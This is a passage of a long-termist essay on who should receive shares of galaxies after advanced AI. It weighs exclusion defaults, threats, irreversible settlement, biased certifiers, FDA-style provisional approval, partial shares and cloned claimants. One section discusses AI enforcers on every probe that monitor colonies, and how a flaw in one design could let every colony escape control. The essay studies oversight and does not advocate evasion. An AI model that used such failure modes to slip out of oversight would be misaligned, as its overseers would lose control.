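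Cederborg tests other procedures in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), and most of them let some group dominate the rest. If the AI follows the majority, a bloc of 51 per cent who agree about everything can have the other 49 per cent tormented, even if the bloc cares very little about it. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would probably deter the bloc, but a majority backed by a powerful AI would face no such risk. Removing the lottery from the parliament brings this problem back.

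Under another procedure, everyone scores every possible outcome. The procedure rescales each person's scores to have the same variance, a measure of their spread, and picks the outcome with the highest total. This gives enormous power to someone like Cederborg's Bob, who gives one outcome the top score and every other outcome the bottom score. With a million possible outcomes, Bob's favourite gets about 1,000 points more from him than any other after rescaling. An ordinary person whose scores are spread evenly has about 3.5 points between best and worst, so Bob can outvote nearly 300 such people, or the whole human race if there are 10²² possible outcomes.

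A third proposal would allow only Pareto improvements, which are changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. But among billions of people, any action by a powerful AI, or its failure to act, would make somebody worse off, so the delegates would have no options to vote on.

Cederborg thinks these procedures share a deeper fault: they give individuals no real say over other people's wishes about them. Suppose Dave likes cracking his knuckles and everyone else wants an AI to change him into someone who doesn't. The AI cannot do what the group wants and also give each person a real say over wishes about themselves, because that would require leaving Dave alone. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes ignoring a wish about someone unless it expresses concern for her wellbeing or she would approve of counting it. The fanatics would keep their influence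 over everything else.

This is a good reply for existing heretics, because it protects them without excluding the fanatics. But the rule covers only people whose wishes the AI consults. The sect could leave its neighbours alone and ask for a galaxy in which to create new heretics, whom the rule would not protect. The argument for exclusion is therefore strong if a share comes with complete freedom over its inhabitants, but much weaker if future inhabitants have the same protection as existing people and somebody can enforce it.

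### Threats

Even a claimant with no wish to hurt anyone might threaten to do so. The people who want to build shrines to themselves, for example, could demand more galaxies in return for not creating and torturing a trillion minds. The argument for excluding such claimants has three premises:

1. A claimant with a share can threaten to create whatever other people most abhor.
2. Some claimants would carry out their threats, if only to make people believe the next one.
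3. On many theories of value, a few executed threats would destroy most of the value of the future.

Shrine builders who would carry out the threat are abhorrent on the definition used here, but an assessor could not tell this from their ultimate aims. Assessors would therefore have to study how claimants bargain as well as what they want. Abhorrent claimants could also be more common than claimants' aims suggest.

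Forethought sees threats as a serious danger to its hopes for moral trade. Both parties to a trade can be glad they met, but someone who is threatened may wish the other party had never existed, whether or not he gives in. Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out, because people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats and so lose resources to those who do.

How bad an executed threat is depends on how good and bad things add up. Some theories put no limit on how good the future can be, while others set a ceiling. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) illustrates the appeal of a ceiling with a utopia of a hundred billion happy and free people. On common-sense intuitions, it would not be worth giving up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of a better future and a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction, however good the better future would be.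 This suggests that the utopia has a large part of the value any future could have.

Suppose there are a million galaxies, and claimants use 1 per cent of them to carry out threats. A galaxy of good lives counts as 1 unit, and a galaxy of misery counts as −1 unless the theory gives misery more weight. If the theory puts a ceiling on value, that ceiling is 100 units.

| Theory of value | Value without threats | Value with threats |
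|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, good and bad count equally | 1,000,000 | 980,000 |
| No ceiling, bad counts 100 times as much | 1,000,000 | −10,000 |
| Ceiling on the total after subtracting the bad | 100 | 100 |
| Ceiling on the good only, no limit on the bad | 100 | −9,900 |

The threats do little or no damage under two of these theories and are disastrous under the other two. In the last row, good lives in the remaining galaxies can't make up for the misery, because the good has already reached its limit. If the bad also had a limit of 100, a universe this large would reach both limits and its total value would be zero.

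Forethought is very uncertain which theory is right and recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. It isn't confident that rival groups would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that the system would last. It also says it hasn't studied the question in depth. Little has been published about threats, partly because people worry that spreading the research could make them more likely.

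Excluding a claimant stops it from making threats only if it has no other means of carrying them out. A powerful group could threaten its neighbours from home, and being denied a galaxy would give it a reason to. Stone, writing on the forum LessWrong, imagines one superpower that can reach other stars and a rival that cannot, and doubts that the rival could convince anyone it would start a mutually destructive war unless it got half the galaxy. That doubt is reasonable for a government that wants to survive, but the sect might be easier to believe, since its members might think punishing heretics was worth dying for. Exclusion could also make a threat more credible by leaving a group with less to lose.

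The argument from threats is therefore strongest against claimants who are weak now but would become dangerous with a share. The newly formed group with its patterns of light is one of these, so excluding it would probably prevent any threat from it. But the group has given no sign that it would threaten anyone. Claimants who already have armies are a more obvious danger, and excluding them is more likely to start a fight than to prevent one.

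### Shares that nobody can take back

Even if an abhorrent claimant never threatens anyone outside its share, removing it may be impossible. This suggests another argument:

1. Once a claimant has settled a distant galaxy, nobody may be able to take the galaxy back.
2. A body that refuses a claimant can change its mind later.
3. When the evidence is inconclusive, it is better to make the mistake that can be corrected.

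Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* supports the first premise. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Those owners might still trade or give away some systems, but the original allocation would strongly influence the final one. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. He isn't confident that the events he has in mind will happen, but if he is right, later generations might be unable to correct the first allocation of distant resources.

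If attackers turn out to have the advantage, irreversibility would be less of a worry, because a body might be able to remove the sect from its galaxy, though perhaps only by killing the sect's victims too. But the sect could also destroy its neighbours, so threats would be a greater worry.

The second premise is weaker because it fails if somebody else settles the galaxy after the refusal. Whether either mistake can be corrected depends on who can recover a galaxy and what happens to the galaxies the body withholds.

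| Arrangement | Can the body correct a wrongful inclusion? | Can it correct a wrongful exclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners can hold their galaxies, and others settle the withheld ones | No | No |
| Owners can hold their galaxies, and the withheld ones stay empty | No | Yes |
| The body can recover galaxies, and others settle the withheld ones | Yes, but too late for some victims | Yes, by moving the new owners |
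| The body can recover galaxies, and the withheld ones stay empty | Yes, but too late for some victims | Yes |

Irreversibility supports exclusion most clearly in the second row. In the first row, both mistakes are permanent, so the body still has to compare how bad they are. In the last two rows, it can correct either mistake, though nobody can undo torture that has already happened.

Being able to keep a galaxy empty can change which choice is best. Suppose the new group has a 25 per cent chance of being abhorrent, and that a wrongful inclusion is twice as bad as a permanent wrongful exclusion. Including the group has an expected loss of 0.5 (0.25 × 2), and excluding it permanently has an expected loss of 0.75, so inclusion is better. But if the body can reserve the galaxy until the evidence is conclusive, and a benign group would lose only 1 per cent of the value of its share through the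 delay, waiting has an expected loss of 0.0075. Waiting remains the best choice unless the chance that somebody else will take the galaxy in the meantime is more than about two in three.

Reserving galaxies is easiest if everybody has to wait. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space, along with treaty clauses that lapse unless governments renew them. Such a ban is fair to the new group because nobody else can settle while the body examines that group. An ordinary presumption of exclusion is less fair because it lets the claimants with the clearest evidence go first. *how to make the future better* points out that resources within the solar system could give one country or company a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, enough to outgrow its rivals without fighting them. Claimants who settled early could likewise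 become more powerful than the body that admitted them, and might then take the galaxies it was holding for everyone else.

### Certifying one's own side

All three arguments for exclusion depend on the body judging claimants fairly. But its members are likely to favour people who share their values. Cederborg's majority of 51 per cent could certify itself and refuse everyone else, and the presumption of exclusion would then protect nobody from that majority.

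Less extreme favouritism would also do harm. In the example of 1,000 claimants, the investigators reached no conclusion about 456 benign claimants and 22.5 abhorrent ones. Suppose half of each group are friends of the certifiers, who admit their friends and refuse the rest. Compared with an honest presumption of exclusion, wrongful inclusions rise from 2.5 to 13.75 and wrongful exclusions fall from 475 to 247. The additional abhorrent claimants admitted are all friends of the certifiers, and only strangers are still refused for lack of evidence.

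The certifiers could do this sincerely. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build an AI to carry out humanity's considered wishes, check the result before it takes effect, and are horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in battle. If they override it, their own values will govern the future. But if nobody checks the result, a mistake in the design could destroy the world. Yudkowsky's off switch is meant to limit both dangers. In Arbital's version, one volunteer sees the result and answers only yes or no, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

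That safeguard works for a single vote on a whole plan, but it would not work for a body that accepts or refuses each claimant separately, because the body could shape the future as it liked by choosing whom to refuse.

Keeping unapproved claimants out of every galaxy would also require a very powerful authority. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make the future 5 per cent less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing control over citizens. If the future is worth 100 when humanity survives without that government, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. A body that excluded every doubtful claimant could similarly do more harm than the claimants would.

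A narrower test might leave less room for favouritism. Arbital describes one as a fallback for a case where most people would choose to own artificial people as slaves. The considered wishes of the AI's sponsors would first decide, yes or no, whether to let everyone's wishes take effect. If not, the AI would start again, leaving out any part of a person's wishes that would disregard everyone else if it had unchecked power. This test, which also applies to the sponsors, concerns how people would treat others and ignores whether their aims seem worthwhile, so it would not exclude harmless people just for being strange. But the AI would use it only if the sponsors' wishes rejected the first result, which is unlikely if that result favoured their own side.

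## Rules between the two defaults

When the case for including a claimant is inconclusive, a charter can use a rule that falls between granting a full share and granting nothing. It could include everyone and then check the result, admit claimants on probation, forbid the worst uses of a share, or give smaller shares.

### Include everyone, then check

Yudkowsky's fallback for a selfish majority is part of a longer procedure. Arbital sets it out for an AI that can work out what people would want after long reflection:

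1. The AI works out the considered wishes of everyone alive.
2. It works out the considered wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed. These can approve or reject the first result but not edit it.
3. If they approve, the AI carries out the first result.
4. If they reject it, the AI starts again with everyone, but drops any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
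5. The contributors' wishes approve or reject the second result.
6. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

The AI ignores any worries people would have about the check, so that the prospect of a veto doesn't change what they turn out to want. It also ignores any hope the contributors have of a better deal in the second round. They are supposed to reject the first result only if it is too horrible to allow.

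The newly formed group with its patterns of light would count from the start without having to prove anything. In a second round, it would stay in unless its members would disregard everyone else. The procedure has hardly any inconclusive cases because it assumes the AI can find out what people would do. Human assessors could not do this, so at step 4 they would still need a default for people whose behavior they could not predict.

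The test in step 4 could also miss people who would own artificial slaves but care a good deal about their human neighbours, unless "others" includes beings who do not exist yet.

Arbital argues that dropping people this way has a kind of poetic justice, because if acting unilaterally is acceptable, the contributors may unilaterally drop anyone who would act that way. Suppose Alice, who contributed nothing, demands that the AI include the part of her that would override everyone else. The contributors can reply that they will try including it, but that if the result is bad enough, they will leave that part out and she will have no "coherent interpersonal grounds" for rebuking them.

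This is a good answer to a tyrant who thinks that the strong may do as they like. But Cederborg's sect could hold a different principle, that people who know the truth may punish heretics and people in error may not interfere. Its members could then consistently complain that the wrong side has the power, but they couldn't give outsiders any reason to accept the complaint, which may be Arbital's only point.

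People who would be callous only if they had unchecked power have a better complaint. A man who has been considerate all his life might become cruel as an emperor, and he can fairly ask not to lose his say because of a temptation he will never face. He could not make this argument if he were asking for a galaxy of his own, because that would give him the kind of power the test is about. Anyone the AI misjudged could also complain without contradicting themselves.

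Arbital defends the last step by arguing that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret building. But if a body dividing galaxies stopped at this point, every galaxy would stay empty, and the benign claimants would lose their shares along with the abhorrent ones. To avoid that, the contributors might approve a plan in which one galaxy in a thousand was a hell.

### Admit now, review later

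American drug law also admits some drugs provisionally, alongside its strict rule. In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) trace this practice to the AIDS crisis, when full trials were delaying treatments for dying patients. Under *accelerated approval*, a company can sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves an early measure, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. A body could similarly give the new group its galaxy on encouraging early evidence and then investigate further.

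The newest count of outcomes for these drugs is Ronnebaum's conference abstract *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, which covers 1992 to 2025 and leaves out vaccines and gene therapies. Companies had confirmed the benefit in 60 per cent of cases, 26 per cent were still in trials, and 14 per cent had ended in withdrawal, or about one in five of the cases no longer in trials. An earlier count that includes vaccines, Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, found 189 confirmations and 45 withdrawals among 344 approvals.

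Confirmation can mean less than it seems. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study of cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 for delaying the disease's growth. Of those that later got full approval, a third had improved neither survival nor quality of life.

Reviews also tend to run late. In 2022, government inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion dates. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* examines cancer drugs approved on trials without a comparison group. The 23 that were later withdrawn had kept their approval for an average of five years, and one had kept it for ten.

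Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, shows how long a manufacturer can delay withdrawal. The FDA approved it in 2011, but the confirmatory trial, which the FDA describes as nearly four times larger than the original, found no benefit for the babies. Officials proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. The final decision came two and a half years after the proposal (Craven 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*).

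In 2022 Congress gave the FDA a faster way to withdraw drugs, and the next contested withdrawal took seven months. Congress also let the agency require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, because patients are less willing to join a trial once they can get the drug without it. A group that already had its galaxy would likewise have less reason to cooperate with inspectors, so the body allocating shares should set up the review before it hands over the group's share.

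A review may not settle whether a drug works. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe Ocaliva, a liver drug whose confirmatory trial failed to show fewer deaths or transplants, although a comparison with untreated patients outside the trial looked favourable. Officials refused full approval in 2024 but left the drug on the market until 2025, when they found more safety problems. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, failed the main test in its trial. The FDA still gave it full approval for patients who could walk, because it seemed to help with some movements that families cared about.

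Provisional admission only postpones the choice of default. If the review is inconclusive, the claimant loses a share that lapses unless renewed but keeps one that continues until revoked. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends the first arrangement for major new institutions. Its example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join.

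A lapsed share is of little use to the body if nobody can recover it. Drug companies usually obey the FDA, and Ronnebaum found that they requested the withdrawal themselves in 92 per cent of cases. The sect would not give up its share voluntarily, and if galaxies are easy to defend, nobody could force it to.

The sect might become less dogmatic before a recall became necessary. Commenters discussed this under the announcement of *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the AI Futures Project recommends how governments should handle advanced AI. One expected dogmatic settlers to change within a couple of thousand years. Another replied that believers could tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and that others would copy them to prove their own devotion. Forethought also expects that zealots may be able to rewrite their own minds so that no evidence could shake their faith. If so, a sect that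 behaved well through a long probation might only be waiting for it to end, and the body would learn little about its aims.

A body could avoid recalling anything by allocating the future in stages. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests allocating only what lies within 1,000 light-years at first, then each further shell of 1,000 light-years by some later contest or civic process. Its argument that people can correct mistakes between rounds applies here too. If the sect behaved badly in the first round, the body could exclude it from the second, but the sect would keep what it already had.

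### Admit, but forbid some uses

The settlers in *AI 2040* get property in space but may not practise slavery or torture there. One commenter objects that such laws are neither sufficient nor well defined. *AI 2040* partly agrees, since it expects that an advanced AI might need to reflect for some time to find the precise limits.

Under this rule the new group would get its galaxy and could do anything there except inflict suffering. Nobody would have to predict what its members will want in a million years, but somebody would have to decide whether the patterns of light can suffer, and the evidence might again be inconclusive. In that case, the patterns could continue if the ban covers only proven suffering, but would have to stop if it covers anything not proven painless. So the body would still need a default, but it would apply to uses of a galaxy instead of to claimants. That is some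 progress, because an inspector can study a machine that exists, and a group that loses one use of its galaxy may have many others.

Enforcing a ban at this distance is difficult. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that punishment after the fact would fail, because news of a crime would arrive too late and the inhabitants of other galaxies would probably prefer not to intervene. It proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry an AI enforcer. The enforcer would stay powerful enough to overrule anyone in the new colony, monitor its computers and large factories, and let no spacecraft leave without a copy of itself. Because the enforcer could prevent torture as well as punish it, threats of torture would no longer be believable.

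Reliable enforcers would greatly reduce the harm from admitting the wrong claimant. Suppose that without them a wrongful inclusion is 40 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion. If enforcers prevented 90 per cent of the expected harm, it would be only 4 times as bad, and the body should exclude a claimant only if it is more than 20 per cent likely to be abhorrent. If they prevented 99 per cent, the threshold would rise to about 71 per cent. The new group, which is 25 per cent likely to be abhorrent, would lose its galaxy in the first case and keep it in the second.

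If the enforcers were all identical, one fault could also free every colony at once. Forethought considers using different designs, but the more designs there are, the likelier it is that at least one is flawed. If each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, a single design carries a 1 per cent chance that every colony escapes control. With 100 designs, the chance that at least one fails is 63 per cent, but probably only a few would. Variety therefore gives better protection against torture, which stays where it happens, but worse protection against a weapon that could destroy the universe, since one escaped colony would be enough.

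Forethought suggests that the enforcers could switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, but concedes that this would not prevent suffering inside a galaxy. To restrain the sect, an enforcer would have to stay on as long as the sect existed. The enforcer's rules would also be hard to get right. An early mistake could last for ever if the rules were difficult to change, but someone could remove the ban on torture if they were easy to change. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal unless there were strong guarantees that the enforcers would do nothing beyond their narrow task.

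Even if the ban worked perfectly, the sect's members could worship and preach in their galaxy but not do what they wanted it for. For them the ban amounts to exclusion, except that nobody else can use the galaxy and they can use its resources to try to defeat the enforcer. A body that identifies such a sect would do better to refuse its claim. Banning certain uses works best for claimants who would cause suffering only as a by-product, such as people who want meat and would accept a painless way of making it.

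### Give a partial share

A body that is unsure about a claimant could give it part of a galaxy. Whether this helps depends on how the two possible losses change with the size of the share.

Let *x* be the fraction of a full share that the claimant gets, with *p* again the probability that it is abhorrent and *k* the cost ratio. Suppose first that both losses are proportional to the share. An abhorrent claimant then does harm *kx*, a benign one loses 1 − *x*, and the expected loss is

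*pkx* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*).

Expected loss plotted against *x* is a straight line, so no partial share can have a lower expected loss than both exclusion and full inclusion. Half a share, for example, has an expected loss exactly halfway between the two.

But many people would get most of what they want from a small part of a galaxy. Suppose that a benign claimant's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, so that a quarter of a share leaves it half satisfied. The expected loss becomes

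*pkx* + (1 − *p*)(1 − √*x*),

which is lowest when √*x* = (1 − *p*)/(2*pk*), provided that this is less than 1.

In the earlier example of 1,000 claimants, 4.7 per cent of the inconclusive cases were abhorrent. If a wrongful inclusion is 40 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion, the formula gives a best share of about 6 per cent. The table shows the expected loss per inconclusive case, counting one wrongful exclusion as 1.

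| Share given | Loss if satisfaction is proportional to the share | Loss if satisfaction rises with its square root |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 6% | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1.42 | 1.22 |
| 100% | 1.88 | 1.88 |

The best partial share reduces the loss by about 13 per cent compared with exclusion. Any share up to about a quarter is at least slightly better than none, so the body would not have to get the size exactly right. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* uses a similar curve to argue that groups whose values are not complete opposites can do better by compromising than by fighting for total control.

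The result also depends on the harm being proportional to the share. If the sect could do half its damage with a quarter of a galaxy, harm would rise with the square root too, and the best choice would again be all or nothing. Someone who thinks that torturing a few thousand people is almost as bad as torturing trillions would attribute nearly all the harm to the first few stars, so to them a 6 per cent share would carry most of the risk of a whole galaxy.

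The formula also gives every group some share, because under a square-root curve the first small part of a share is worth much more than its size suggests. The new group, at 25 per cent, would get 0.14 per cent of a galaxy, or about 140 million of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars. A group that was 99 per cent likely to be abhorrent would still get about 1,600 stars. That result is an artefact of the curve and doesn't justify giving stars to probable torturers, so a charter using this method would also need a cut-off.

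Some benign claimants, such as total utilitarians, consider a small share nearly as bad as none. Forethought thinks such views might become more common as people reflect with the help of advanced AI. If so, partial shares would help fewer claimants in the future than today.

The sect could also turn its small share into a large one by buying stars from its neighbours until it had a galaxy. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* proposes a ban on selling or leasing shares, like existing bans on selling organs. It cites Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold most of them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. But a ban would also stop the common-sense majority and the total utilitarians from trading the Milky Way for everything beyond it. The body could instead decide whether to approve each sale, but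 it would then have to judge the buyer.

### Claimants made to order

Any rule that gives something to every doubtful claimant can be abused by people who can create more claimants. A commenter on the same essay warns that people could break a system of equal shares by cloning themselves or quickly raising loyal offspring. If the sect is one of 1,000 claimants with equal shares and makes 999 copies of itself, it and its copies will be entitled to 1,000 of 1,999 shares, just over half of everything.

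The reply in the discussion is to treat all clones of an entity as one entity. This works for exact copies, but the sect could make minds that differed in everything except their loyalty.

A charter could instead presume inclusion for people who exist when it takes effect and exclusion for claimants created later. In Ullmann-Margalit's terms, the main justification would be procedural, because a presumption of inclusion can't work for long if anyone can manufacture the claimants it favours. There is also an epistemic reason. Creators can choose what their creations want, so the base rate among existing people is weak evidence about made-to-order minds. Arbital draws a similar line around everyone now alive.

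A presumption of exclusion would not be enough by itself, because someone could mass-produce minds with simple, fixed and harmless aims, such as building shrines to their maker, and each could prove that it was benign. The charter would also have to make new claimants take their shares from whoever created them. The sect's 999 copies would then divide only the sect's own share. The second default would matter only when new claimants wanted something from the common stock.

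Two defaults would disadvantage some people, such as a child born the day after the charter takes effect. She is as much a person as a child born the day before, and she didn't choose her parents or their wealth. A body could reserve some galaxies for later generations and limit how many claims any one creator can add. It should also separate the right to a share from the right to protection, because a heretic whom the sect creates needs a ban on torture and a way to leave far more than she needs a share.

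It could be hard to decide whether members of the new group count as new claimants, because they may have altered their own minds beyond recognition. If every deep change made someone a new claimant, people would lose the presumption of inclusion by changing, and might avoid doing so. If no change did, a person could replace himself with something the charter was never meant to include. One solution would be to let each existing person pass a single claim to a single successor, however different. The group's members would then keep the presumption of inclusion, but they could not multiply their claims by splitting into more minds.
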